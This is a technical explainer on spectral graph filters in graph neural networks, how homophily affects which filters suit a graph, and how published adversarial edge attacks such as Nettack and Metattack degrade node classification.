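# Low-pass and high-pass graph filters and the vulnerability of graph neural networks to adversarial edges

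## Node classification on graphs and attacks on edges

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graph data. A graph is a set of nodes, such as papers, people or bank accounts, and a set of edges that join pairs of nodes, such as citations, friendships or payments. The model computes a vector of numbers for each node from the node's own data and that of the nodes around it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields of application, including recommendation, drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection.

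The rule a GNN uses to combine a node with its neighbours acts as a filter. A low-pass filter averages neighbours, which makes them more alike, while a high-pass filter keeps the difference between a node and its neighbours. Both depend on the edges, so an attacker who can add or delete edges can change a node's prediction without touching its data. The harm a false edge does depends on the filter, the graph and how the attacker picked the edge, and researchers have made competing claims about which filters are most robust.

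### The task and the model

In node classification, every node has a list of features and belongs to one of a few classes, but most nodes' classes are unknown and the model has to predict them. The standard example is Cora, a citation network. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) used a version with 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven subject classes. A paper's features record which of 1,433 words occur in it. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all. Citing and cited papers supply useful extra evidence about a paper's class, because there are so few labels and the texts are short and lack many of the words typical of their subject.

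The same work introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which the best-known attacks on GNNs take as their victim. One GCN layer has three steps. Each node forms a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors. The layer then multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, the same matrix for every node. Finally it applies a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. As a formula:

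H′ = σ(Âₛ H W)

Here H holds the current vectors, one row per node, and H′ holds the new ones. In the first layer, H is the feature matrix X. W is the learned matrix and σ is the nonlinear function. The normalised adjacency Â represents the graph as a table with a row and a column for every node. The entry for an edge between u and v is 1/√(degree of u × degree of v), where a node's degree is its number of edges, and the entry for an unconnected pair is zero. The subscript s marks Kipf and Welling's version, which first joins every node to itself with a "self-loop", raising each degree by one.

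Suppose a node has three neighbours, each of which also has three edges. Adding self-loops raises all these degrees to four, so every term in the sum, including the node's own features, gets the weight 1/√(4 × 4) = 1/4. If one neighbour is instead a hub with 99 edges, its weight falls to 1/√(4 × 100) = 1/20. Neighbours with fewer edges therefore get more weight.

The usual GCN stacks two such layers and turns the output into class probabilities with the softmax function, so a node's prediction depends on everything within two steps of it. Training fits the weights to the labelled nodes only, but the computation uses the features and edges of all nodes, a setting called transductive. An attacker who alters edges among the unlabelled nodes therefore also alters the training data.

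### How often neighbours agree

Averaging over neighbours helps when neighbours tend to belong to the same class. The homophily ratio h measures this tendency as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. *How does Heterophily Impact Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reports h for five graphs that recur in later sections. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation networks, FB100 is a Facebook social network, and Snap Patents is a sample from a network of patents. The last column gives the ratio that random wiring would produce if all classes were equally large, which is one divided by the number of classes.

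| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | h | h under random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| FB100 | 2,032 | 78,733 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Snap Patents | 4,562 | 12,103 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

A graph is homophilic when h is high and heterophilic when it is low, but h is only meaningful relative to the random level in the last column. FB100 has an h of 0.53, and with two classes, random edges would give 0.50, so a user's class is almost no help in predicting a friend's class. Snap Patents is below its random level, so its edges join different classes somewhat more often than random edges would. FB100 is also far denser than the other graphs. Its nodes have about 77 edges on average, compared with three to five in the others.

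### Who changes the edges

Fraud detection shows why someone would attack a graph's edges. An online marketplace can treat accounts as nodes and transactions or shared reviews as edges, and train a GNN to label each account honest or fraudulent. A fraudster who knows that the detector uses an account's connections can befriend or trade with honest users. *SCFCRC*, a 2025 paper on a fraud detector, calls this "relation camouflage".

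The *SCFCRC* paper points out that links between fraudsters and legitimate users break the assumption that neighbours are alike. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated groups of fraudsters who create such links together, in graphs of spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. GNNs are also used in computer networks to label traffic as benign or malicious. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) ranks changes to the graph as a greater threat to these detectors than changes to the traffic features, because the detectors rely heavily on neighbourhoods.

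Most experiments fix the set of nodes and let the attacker connect or disconnect any pair. An adversarial edge is one that the attacker adds or removes in this way to cause a wrong prediction. Real fraudsters, by contrast, can open new accounts, an attack that Choi and colleagues study, but can seldom delete a tie between two other users.

Attackers also differ in their goals. A targeted attack is meant to change the predicted label of one chosen node, such as the fraudster's own account, while an untargeted attack is meant to lower accuracy across the graph.

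Timing separates poisoning from evasion. In poisoning, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the model learns its weights from the false edges. In evasion, the model has finished training on the clean graph and meets the false edges only when it makes predictions. Writing A for the original graph, A′ for the altered one and θ for the model's weights, the attacker's problem in both cases is:

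maximise loss(θ, A′) over all A′ within the budget

In an evasion attack θ is constant, but in a poisoning attack θ results from training on A′. This makes the poisoning problem much harder to solve, since each candidate edge would in principle require retraining the model.

Poisoning and evasion can do harm in different ways. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, poisoned a quarter of the edges of Cora-ML, a somewhat larger relative of Cora. Weights trained on the clean graph gave 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one, while weights trained on the poisoned graph gave only 52% on the clean one, so nearly all the damage came through training. The attacker chose these edges to spoil training, however, and attacks designed for evasion do hurt a model with fixed weights. Still, an argument about how a filter passes on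 the effect of a false edge when the weights are fixed covers evasion directly and poisoning only in part.

The perturbation budget caps the number of edges the attacker may change. It represents the cost of an attack and the risk of discovery. For untargeted attacks, it is usually a share of all edges. On Cora, 5% is about 250 edges, and the 20% that Zhu and colleagues allow is about 1,000. For targeted attacks, they allow as many changes as the target has edges, so an attacker who only adds edges can double the target's number of neighbours. That means three or four changes for a typical node on Citeseer and more than seventy on FB100.

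Even an attacker with a small budget has many possible edge changes to choose from. Cora has about three million pairs of nodes and only 5,069 edges, so there are about 600 possible insertions for every possible deletion.

An attack's strength also depends on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) defines a "grey-box" attacker as one who has the training data and labels but not the victim model. This attacker trains a surrogate model, computes the attack on it, and hopes that the same edges will fool the victim. An adaptive attack directly targets the model and defence under test. This matters because any attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a weak attack gives a loose one, as *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) explains.

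### Four attacks

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduces Nettack, an attack on the classification of a chosen target node. Nettack makes one change at a time to raise the surrogate model's score for the highest-scoring wrong class relative to its score for the target's original class. It can alter edges at the target or only at nearby nodes, and it rejects changes that would noticeably distort the graph's degree distribution.

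Metattack, by Zügner and Günnemann, is an untargeted poisoning attack. It treats the graph as a hyperparameter and differentiates through the surrogate model's whole training run to compute how each possible edge change would affect the loss after training. It then makes the most harmful change and repeats the process.

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. It replaces each yes-or-no edge change with a number between 0 and 1, takes gradient steps that lower the victim model's accuracy while staying within the limit on edge changes, and then samples actual edge changes from the result. The MinMax variant is for a victim model that is retrained, and it alternates between updating the edges and updating the model's weights. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that this alternation has proved weaker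 than computing an evasion attack and training the victim model on the resulting graph.

DICE stands for "Disconnect Internally, Connect Externally". Waniek, Michalak and colleagues devised it in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016) to help a group evade community-detection software by cutting ties among its members and forming ties with outsiders. As an attack on GNNs, it deletes random edges within classes and inserts random edges between classes, without any optimisation.

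DICE is a useful baseline for Metattack because it uses the true class of every node, which Metattack does not have. Metattack's changes follow a similar pattern, and on Cora-ML 71% of them insert edges between nodes of different classes. Yet Zügner and Günnemann found that, with 5% of edges changed, DICE raised the GCN's error from 16.6% to 18.0%, while Metattack raised it to 24.5%. Joining nodes of different classes is therefore only part of what makes an edge harmful, and they did not explain the rest.

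Nettack and Metattack also share a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, which computes its class scores as Âₛ²XW. This surrogate averages over neighbours, and both attacks pick edges that hurt such averaging. A model with a different filter may be less affected partly because the edges were chosen to mislead a model that averages.

### The accuracy a model has without edges

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is an ordinary neural network that uses each node's features and ignores the graph. Edge changes cannot affect it, so its accuracy is the minimum a GNN should reach under an edge attack. If a GNN scores below the MLP, its user would have done better to ignore the edges. This comparison applies only to edge attacks, since an attacker who can change features can fool an MLP too.

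How much a GCN outperforms the MLP baseline on clean graphs varies widely between datasets. Zhu and colleagues measured 83.1% for the GCN against 64.6% for the MLP on Cora, and 75.3% against 67.7% on Citeseer. On Snap Patents both scored about 26%, and on FB100 the GCN scored lower than the MLP, at 54.2% against 56.6%. On those last two graphs, using the edges offers a GCN little or no benefit and can still reduce its performance.

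On Cora, a GCN outperforms an MLP, which ignores the edges, unless the attack is sizeable. *β-GNN* (2025) reports that the GCN's accuracy falls from 83.6% on the clean graph to 74.8% at a perturbation level of 10% and 58.7% at 20%, while the MLP's stays between 62% and 64%. The level at which the MLP overtakes the GCN depends on the attack and the data. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) puts it at a budget of about 10% on Cora-ML, and Zügner and Günnemann found that 5% was enough on Citeseer, where the GCN's lead is smaller.

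A GNN can still be the right choice even if it is less accurate than the MLP under attack. On the *β-GNN* figures, someone who cared only about average accuracy would still prefer the GCN unless they expected the 20% attack more than about four times in five. Average accuracy is less useful to a fraud team, because the errors fall on the accounts it wants to catch. When Zhu and colleagues poisoned Citeseer with Nettack, the GCN labelled 21% of the target nodes correctly and the MLP 71%. The MLP also beat every GNN they tried there, including those with built-in defences, but its lead over the best of them was under three percentage points, within the spread between runs.

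## What makes a graph filter low-pass or high-pass

A signal on a graph is a list of one feature's values at every node, such as whether each paper in a citation graph contains the word "protein". A graph filter is a matrix that turns one signal into another. The names low-pass and high-pass come from audio, where a low-pass filter keeps slow vibrations and removes fast ones. A graph has no time axis, so a signal's frequency instead depends on how much its values change between nodes joined by an edge, with larger changes meaning higher frequency.

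### Frequency as variation across edges

The normalised Laplacian, L = I − Â, makes this precise. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every signal as it is, and Â is the normalised adjacency without self-loops. When L acts on a signal x, it gives each node its own value minus the weighted sum of its neighbours' values. Multiplying by x once more combines these differences into one number for the whole graph:

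xᵀLx = Σ (x_u/√d_u − x_v/√d_v)², summed over all edges u–v

where d_u is the degree of node u. The proof, which Chien, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network*, give in an appendix, is short. Write a_u for x_u/√d_u. The I in L contributes the sum of x_u² over all nodes, which is the sum of d_u a_u². Node u lies on d_u edges, so this equals a_u² + a_v² summed over the edges. The Â in L takes away 2a_u a_v for each edge. Each edge is left with a_u² − 2a_u a_v + a_v², the square of the difference.

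The formula also shows why no frequency exceeds 2. The square (a_u − a_v)² is at most 2(a_u² + a_v²), so xᵀLx is at most 2xᵀx, with equality only if a_u = −a_v on every edge.

An eigenvector of L is a signal x that L multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue λ. A graph with n nodes has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another. If an eigenvector has length 1, xᵀLx equals λ, so the eigenvalue, or graph frequency, measures how much the signal varies across edges. *Simplified Graph Convolution with Heterophily* (2022) calls signals with low eigenvalues "smooth" and those with high eigenvalues "rough".

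"Smooth" has a slightly unusual meaning here, because the formula divides each value by √d before comparing. The smoothest eigenvector, with λ = 0, has values proportional to √d, so a paper with 16 citation links has four times the value of a paper with one. The eigenvector is constant only if all nodes have the same degree.

Any signal is a sum of eigenvectors, and a filter multiplies the part at each frequency λ by a number g(λ). *Label Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning via Graph Filtering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) calls g the frequency response. Since L = I − Â, the matrix  multiplies an eigenvector by 1 − λ, so we can find g for a filter made from  by replacing  with 1 − λ and I with 1. The low-pass filter I +  has the response 2 − λ, which falls from 2 to 0 as the frequency rises. The high-pass filter I − Â, which is L itself, has the response λ, which rises from 0 to 2.

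### A ring of four nodes

Join four nodes in a ring and give them the values (3, 1, 3, 1). Every node has two edges, so every edge has the weight 1/√(2 × 2) = 1/2, and Â replaces each value with the mean of the two neighbours' values, which gives (1, 3, 1, 3). Halving the two filters keeps the results on the original scale:

(I + Â)/2 returns (2, 2, 2, 2)

(I − Â)/2 returns (1, −1, 1, −1)

The low-pass output is the average level, and the high-pass output is each node's deviation from it. They add up to the original signal because the responses 1 − λ/2 and λ/2 add up to 1. Both outputs are eigenvectors of L, with frequencies 0 and 2 respectively. The ring's other two eigenvectors, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), have frequency 1. In both, each node's neighbours average to zero, so Â maps them to zero and each filter halves them.

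If the 3s and 1s marked two classes, the low-pass filter would have erased the distinction, which is why the choice of filter depends on homophily.

Huang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks*, calculate that I + Â multiplies the distance between linked nodes u and v by 1 − 1/√(d_u d_v), while I − Â multiplies it by 1 + 1/√(d_u d_v). This calculation ignores the two nodes' other neighbours. On the ring, it predicts that a gap of 2 becomes 1 under I + Â and 3 under I − Â, but the true results are 0 and 4. A high-pass filter strengthens sharp differences relative to gentle ones, but it does not always widen gaps. For example, I − Â halves every difference in an eigenvector with λ = 0.5.

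### Averaging the neighbours alone

Using Â by itself, which averages the neighbours and leaves out the node's own value, passes the highest frequency as strongly as the lowest, so it is not a low-pass filter even though it averages. Its response is 1 − λ, which is 1 at frequency 0, zero at frequency 1 and −1 at frequency 2. On the ring, Â kept both the average level and the alternation at full strength, but flipped the sign of the alternation. *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks* (NT and Maehara, 2019) compares it to a band-stop filter, which removes the middle frequencies and passes both ends. Applying Â twice gives the response (1 − λ)² and returns the original (3, 1, 3, 1), because even powers of Â have a response of 1 at both ends.

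Whether Â still counts as low-pass depends on the graph and on the definition. A frequency of exactly 2 requires opposite values across every edge. This is possible only if some connected part of the graph is bipartite, meaning that its nodes split into two groups and every edge joins one group to the other. The ring is bipartite, and so is a pair of nodes with no other neighbours. If no connected part is bipartite, the size of 1 − λ is below 1 at every frequency above zero, so NT and Maehara classify Â as low-pass.

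Chien and colleagues use the same standard, under which a filter is low-pass if it shrinks every other frequency relative to frequency 0. This standard is loose enough to include a filter that removes everything at λ = 1 and passes 95% at λ = 1.95. Li and colleagues are stricter and call the filter 1 − λ low-pass for λ between 0 and 1 but not between 1 and 2.

### What self-loops change

Kipf and Welling derived their network from I + Â, which is low-pass in the strict sense. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out a drawback in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*: K stacked layers have the response (2 − λ)^K, so the smoothest part of the signal doubles at every layer. The final GCN instead uses Âₛ, the version with self-loops.

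On the ring, the self-loops raise each node's degree to three, so each node's new value is the average of its own value and its two neighbours' values. The output is (1.67, 2.33, 1.67, 2.33). The signal's average is unchanged, while the alternation shrinks to a third of its size, still with its sign flipped. The self-loops lower the top frequency from 2 to 4/3, so the filter multiplies the alternation by 1 − 4/3 = −1/3.

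If all nodes have degree d, self-loops multiply every frequency by d/(d + 1). For graphs with mixed degrees, Balcilar, Renton and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks in a Spectral Perspective*, approximate the GCN's response as 1 − λp/(p + 1), where p is the average degree. On Cora, Wu and colleagues found that self-loops lower the top frequency from 2 to about 1.5. The response there is still 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so they overstate the change when they write that it eliminates the effect of negative responses. A standard GCN has two layers, which square this response to 0.25, so its filtering passes only a quarter of the sharpest variation on Cora and all of the smoothest. The filtering is therefore low-pass in practice, although its response is lowest at frequency 1 and rises again beyond it.

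The effect is much weaker in dense graphs. With FB100's average of about 77 edges per node, the approximation lowers frequencies by only about 1%, so the top frequency depends almost entirely on the graph itself. NT and Maehara proved that heavier self-loops lower every frequency above zero. Very heavy self-loops would push all frequencies close to zero, and the filter would then pass everything without smoothing it.

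On clean citation graphs these distinctions make little difference to accuracy. Kipf and Welling tried several versions of the layer in the same two-layer network, with 100 runs of each:

| What each layer multiplies the features by | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Âₛ (with self-loops) | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
| Â (neighbours only) | 80.5% | 68.7% | 77.8% |
| I + Â | 79.2% | 69.3% | 77.4% |
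| I and Â, with separate learned weights | 80.0% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| I (an MLP, no edges) | 55.1% | 46.5% | 71.4% |

On Cora, every version that uses the edges beats the MLP by at least 24 points, and these versions differ by little more than two points. Two layers of Â can pass the highest frequencies at full strength, but this did the model little harm.

### SGC and APPNP

Strictly speaking, only a linear operation has a frequency response, and the GCN's ReLU is not linear. It turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into (1, 0, 1, 0), adding a constant component of 1/2 that the input lacked. Wu and colleagues removed the ReLU to get simple graph convolution (SGC), which multiplies the features K times by Âₛ and then trains a linear classifier on the result. Its frequency response is exactly (1 − λ)^K, where λ is now a frequency of the graph with self-loops. Wu and colleagues found SGC about as accurate as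 the GCN, although NT and Maehara measured its accuracy as one to four points lower on the three citation graphs. With K = 2, SGC has the same form as the surrogate model that Nettack and Metattack use.

With a large K, nodes lose almost everything that sets them apart, a problem known as oversmoothing. Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, avoid it with a model called APPNP. An MLP first turns each node's features into class scores H. Starting from Z = H, the model then repeats this step:

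Z ← (1 − α)ÂₛZ + αH

Each time, a share α of a node's new score comes from its own initial score, and the rest comes from averaging the current scores around it. If the step is repeated without end, Z settles at α(I − (1 − α)Âₛ)⁻¹H, which has the response

g(λ) = α / (α + (1 − α)λ)

This response is positive and falls steadily as λ rises, so APPNP is low-pass in the strict sense. A larger self-weight α makes the response flatter, and at α = 1 the model is an MLP.

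If the observed features are a smooth signal plus noise, the signal can be estimated by finding one that is close to the observations but varies little across edges. NT and Maehara show that the best compromise, with equal weight on both aims, has the response 1/(1 + λ), which is APPNP's response at α = 1/2. The GCN's response, 1 − λ, is a first-order approximation to it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HEROFILTER*, give 1/(1 + λ) as the response of the GCN itself, but this agrees with 1 − λ only near λ = 0. At λ = 2, 1/(1 + λ) is 1/3, while 1 − λ is −1.

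### Filters with negative weights

GPR-GNN, the model of Chien and colleagues, also starts from an MLP's scores H. It then outputs a weighted sum of every stage of averaging:

Z = γ₀H + γ₁ÂₛH + γ₂Âₛ²H + … + γ_K Âₛ^K H

The filter's response is the polynomial Σ γ_k (1 − λ)^k. The weights γ_k are learned jointly with the MLP, and the experiments use K = 10. SGC's filter is the special case where only the last weight is non-zero, and APPNP's has fixed weights that shrink by a factor of 1 − α at each step.

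Chien and colleagues prove that non-negative weights which sum to 1 always give a low-pass filter, in their loose sense, unless all the weight is on γ₀. Negative weights can also give a high-pass filter. The odd powers of 1 − λ are positive below λ = 1 and negative above it, so a negative weight on them weakens low frequencies and strengthens high ones. For example, if the weights alternate as γ_k = (−1/2)^k, the response approaches 1/(1.5 − 0.5λ) as K grows, which rises with λ. The table compares this response with those of the other models at frequencies of the graph with self-loops, up to Cora's maximum of about 1.5.

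| Model | Response | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGC, K = 1 | 1 − λ | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| SGC, K = 2 | (1 − λ)² | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| APPNP, α = 0.1 | 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9λ) | 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| GPR-GNN, alternating weights | 1/(1.5 − 0.5λ) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.33 |

When Chien and colleagues trained GPR-GNN on Pubmed, it learned only positive weights. On Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, the learned weights alternated in sign.

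GPR-GNN applies the same weights everywhere in the graph. The frequency adaptation graph convolutional network (FAGCN) can instead add one neighbour and subtract another. Bo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Low-frequency Information in Graph Convolutional Networks*, start from the filters εI + Â and εI − Â, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1, and let the model mix them differently for each neighbour. The mixture simplifies to

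h′_u = εh_u + Σ c_uv h_v / √(d_u d_v), summed over the neighbours v of u

The coefficient c_uv is tanh(wᵀ[h_u ‖ h_v]). The model joins the two nodes' vectors end to end, takes a weighted sum with learned weights w, and applies tanh to map the result to between −1 and 1. A coefficient near 1 adds the neighbour's vector, as a GCN does, one near −1 subtracts it, and one near 0 leaves it out. In the full model, the first term uses the node's initial vector in every layer so that later layers do not lose it.

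The two starting filters, εI + Â and εI − Â, equal I + Â and I − Â only when ε = 1. On Cora, Bo and colleagues set ε to 0.2. At that value, εI − Â multiplies the smoothest signal by −0.8 and the roughest by 1.2, so it keeps most of the smooth part's magnitude.

FAGCN has no single response g(λ) because its coefficients differ from edge to edge. *Muti-scale Graph Neural Network with Signed-attention for Social Bot Detection* (2023) treats a K-layer FAGCN as a combination of (1 − λ + ε)^K and (λ − 1 + ε)^K. These are the responses when all coefficients are 1 and when all are −1, respectively, but a trained model need not be a mixture of the two. Balcilar and colleagues give no response for the graph attention network, an earlier model that computes a weight for each neighbour from the features, as FAGCN does, but keeps all weights positive.

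On two Wikipedia networks, FAGCN gave negative coefficients to many edges between nodes of different classes. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, its coefficients were positive even on such edges, so it behaved like a low-pass model. A model that can subtract a misleading neighbour therefore may not learn to do so. Later designs choose the sign in other ways. For example, GGCN, as described in *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024), bases it on the cosine similarity between the two nodes' features.

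### Keeping high frequencies without a high-pass filter

A model can preserve high frequencies without emphasizing them. Balcilar and colleagues note that an MLP has a response of 1 at every frequency, which makes it an all-pass filter. On the ring, an all-pass filter returns (3, 1, 3, 1) unchanged, whereas (I − Â)/2 removes the shared level and returns (1, −1, 1, −1). Unlike an MLP, I − Â is exposed to edge attacks, because it gives each edge the same weight as I + Â does, but with the opposite sign.

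Many GNNs have a separate channel for a node's own features. The simplest form is XW₀ + ÂXW₁, with one learned matrix for the node and another for its neighbours. If training makes the two matrices equal, the filter is the low-pass I + Â. If W₁ = −W₀, it is the high-pass I − Â, and if W₁ = 0, the model ignores the edges. A separate channel therefore allows a high-pass filter but does not guarantee one. Kipf and Welling's comparison included this form, and the separate weights brought no gain. *Revisiting the Message Passing in Heterophilous Graph Neural Networks* (2024) observes that FAGCN has both a separate term for the node itself and signed weights for its neighbours. FAGCN's accuracy alone therefore cannot show which of the two helps.

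### The claim that GNNs are only low-pass filters

In their 2019 paper, subtitled "All We Have is Low-Pass Filters", NT and Maehara concluded that GNNs "only perform low-pass filtering on feature vectors". They based this on the mathematics of Âₛ and on the assumption that the informative part of the features is low-frequency and the rest is noise.

They tested the assumption on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed by splitting the features into frequencies, rebuilding them from only the lowest ones and training an MLP on the result. Accuracy tended to peak within the lowest fifth of the spectrum, and on Cora adding higher frequencies only reduced it. An MLP trained on features smoothed beforehand reached 80.9% on Cora, compared with 80.0% for the GCN, a difference within the spread between runs. Smoothing the features therefore seems to account for nearly all of the GCN's advantage over an MLP on these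 graphs.

This evidence comes from homophilic citation graphs and from models that multiply features by a normalised adjacency matrix. Even in 2019, the claim was not true of all GNNs. ChebNet, a 2016 model that Kipf and Welling simplified to obtain the GCN, learns a weighted sum of several filters. According to Balcilar and colleagues, the first two have the responses 1 and 2λ/λ_max − 1, where λ_max is the graph's highest frequency. With equal weights, they add up to 2λ/λ_max, which is a high-pass filter. GPR-GNN and FAGCN were later designed specifically to learn filters that need not be low-pass, and Bo and colleagues presented FAGCN as a reply to the idea that a GNN needs only low frequencies. The claim remains true of SGC and APPNP, and broadly true of the GCN.

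Learned filters are often neither low-pass nor high-pass. Zhang and colleagues trained adaptable filters on nine synthetic graphs in which the share of neighbours from other classes ranged from 10% to 90%. At 10%, the learned filter responded strongly to middle frequencies as well as low ones, and at 90% it still responded strongly to low frequencies.

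## Which filter suits graphs whose neighbours agree or differ

A common rule of thumb pairs homophilic graphs with low-pass filters and heterophilic graphs with high-pass ones. The rule has a sound mathematical basis, since the labels form a signal on the graph and the homophily ratio determines that signal's average frequency. But it fails on many graphs, because a filter's success also depends on how noisy the features are, how many classes there are and whether all nodes follow the same pattern.

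### The average frequency of the labels

Take a graph with N nodes and two classes, in which every node has d edges. Let the signal y be +1 on one class and −1 on the other. In the sum xᵀLx from the previous section, an edge within a class now contributes nothing, and an edge between classes contributes (2/√d)² = 4/d. The graph has Nd/2 edges, and a share 1 − h of them join different classes, so

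yᵀLy = (1 − h) × Nd/2 × 4/d = 2N(1 − h)

Now write y as a sum of eigenvectors of L, where αᵢ is the amount of the eigenvector with frequency λᵢ. Then yᵀLy is also Σ αᵢ²λᵢ, and the squares αᵢ² add up to yᵀy = N. Dividing by 2N gives

1 − h = ½ × (Σ αᵢ²λᵢ) / N

The last factor is an average of the frequencies, each weighted by its share of the label signal. The share of edges between classes is therefore half this average. The average is 0.4 at h = 0.8, 1 at h = 0.5, and 2, the highest possible frequency, at h = 0.

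Lei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *EvenNet*, state the result as 1 − h = Σ αᵢ²λᵢ / (2Σ λᵢ), which is the same formula because the eigenvalues of L add up to N. They show that it holds for graphs with unequal degrees if the unnormalised Laplacian, D − A, replaces L, where A has a 1 for every edge and D has the degrees on its diagonal.

The identity determines only the average frequency of the label signal. In a four-node ring labelled (+, +, −, −), half the edges join different classes, so h = 0.5, and the whole signal is at frequency 1. A graph made of two separate four-node rings, one labelled (+, +, +, +) and the other (+, −, +, −), also has h = 0.5, but half its signal is at frequency 0 and half at frequency 2. A filter that removes the middle frequencies would erase the labels in the first graph but preserve them in the second.

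The average frequency also depends on the number of classes. For C equally large classes on a regular graph, the same calculation, without the constant part of each class signal, gives (1 − h) × C/(C − 1). With seven classes, this is at most 1.17, which occurs when no edge joins two nodes of the same class. Only graphs with very few classes can have labels that are mostly high-frequency.

A high-pass filter may not be the best choice even when the labels are high-frequency. Lei and colleagues consider two extremes. If the features predict the classes with almost no noise, a filter that passes every frequency is ideal, and an MLP is enough. If noise dominates the features, the ideal response is proportional to the labels' spectrum, so the filter keeps the frequencies where the labels are strong and removes the rest. Most real data lies between these extremes, so the best filter is a compromise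 between these two filters.

### Averaging when every neighbour differs

Plain averaging can work even on a perfectly heterophilic graph. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (Ma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with blue nodes, whose feature is 0, and orange nodes, whose feature is 1. Every edge joins a blue node to an orange one. After one round of averaging over neighbours, all blue nodes have the value 1 and all orange nodes have the value 0. The two classes have swapped values, but a classifier can separate them as easily as before.

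As on the ring of four nodes, Â reverses the difference between the classes without weakening it, while I + Â would erase it. The GCN's filter falls between the two because of its self-loops. If every node has d edges, a blue node ends up with d/(d + 1) and an orange one with 1/(d + 1). With ten edges per node, these values are 0.91 and 0.09, but with one edge per node, both are 0.5 and the classes cannot be told apart.

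Real neighbourhoods are less tidy, so Ma and colleagues also analyse random graphs with two classes and noisy features. Averaging over d neighbours has two effects. It multiplies the distance between the class means by |2h − 1|, because the neighbours are a mixture of both classes, and it divides the noise by √d. A linear classifier therefore makes fewer errors after averaging if

d > 1/(2h − 1)²

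The condition is the same for h and 1 − h. A node needs at least two neighbours when h is 0.9 or 0.1, seven when it is 0.7 or 0.3, and 26 when it is 0.6 or 0.4. (For h = 0.9, Ma and colleagues print a threshold of 1.23 where their formula gives 1.56, but both round up to two.) At h = 0.5 no number of neighbours is enough. The symmetry follows from the identity above, because 2h − 1 is the response of Â, 1 − λ, at the labels' average frequency of 2(1 − h). Plain averaging therefore has the most difficulty with labels whose average frequency is near 1, the middle of the spectrum.

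For FB100, for example, the Facebook network with two classes and an h of 0.53, the formula requires about 280 neighbours, but the average user has 77. This is consistent with the GCN's failure to match the MLP on FB100, although the theory assumes that features and friendships are independent, which is not true of real data.

To test the idea with more classes, Ma and colleagues added edges between classes to Cora in a fixed pattern, for example linking papers of the first class only to papers of two particular other classes. As h fell from its original 0.81, the GCN's accuracy first dropped and then recovered, reaching 86% at h = 0.25, higher than on the original graph. When they instead chose the other class at random, accuracy fell and did not recover. Bringing h down to 0.25 takes more than two new edges for each original one, and they used the true labels to place them, so the experiment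 shows that heterophily can be informative, but not that it usually is.

### Which patterns separate the classes

With more than two classes, graphs with the same h can have very different neighbourhoods. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks*, describe each class by its neighbourhood distribution, meaning the share of its nodes' neighbours that belong to each class. They prove that one round of averaging multiplies the ratio of signal to noise between two classes by a "separability gain":

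gain = √(d/2) × distance between the two neighbourhood distributions

Here d is the average degree. In the two-class case, the distributions are (h, 1 − h) and (1 − h, h), and the gain is √d × |2h − 1|. Requiring a gain above 1 gives Ma and colleagues' condition again. Wang and colleagues call heterophily good if the gain is above about 1 for every pair of classes, bad if it is below that for every pair, and mixed otherwise.

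Small changes in the mix of neighbours' classes can greatly change a GCN's accuracy. In one set of synthetic graphs with five classes and 25 edges per node, a share a of each node's neighbours came from its own class, 2a from the next class and the rest equally from the other three. The GCN scored 89.2% at a = 0.25, 71.8% at a = 0.20 and 59.9% at a = 0.18, while an MLP scored 71.1%. All three graphs are heterophilic by the usual standard, and their values of h, which equals a here, differ by at most 0.07.

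The theory fits real graphs less well. Wang and colleagues lower the threshold from 1 to about 0.2 for real graphs, arguing that features and edges are correlated in them. Even with the lower threshold, Squirrel counts only as mixed, with gains between 0.08 and 0.41, yet the GCN beat the MLP there by 24 points. A fault in the dataset, described below, probably explains some of that lead.

### Graphs that mix both patterns

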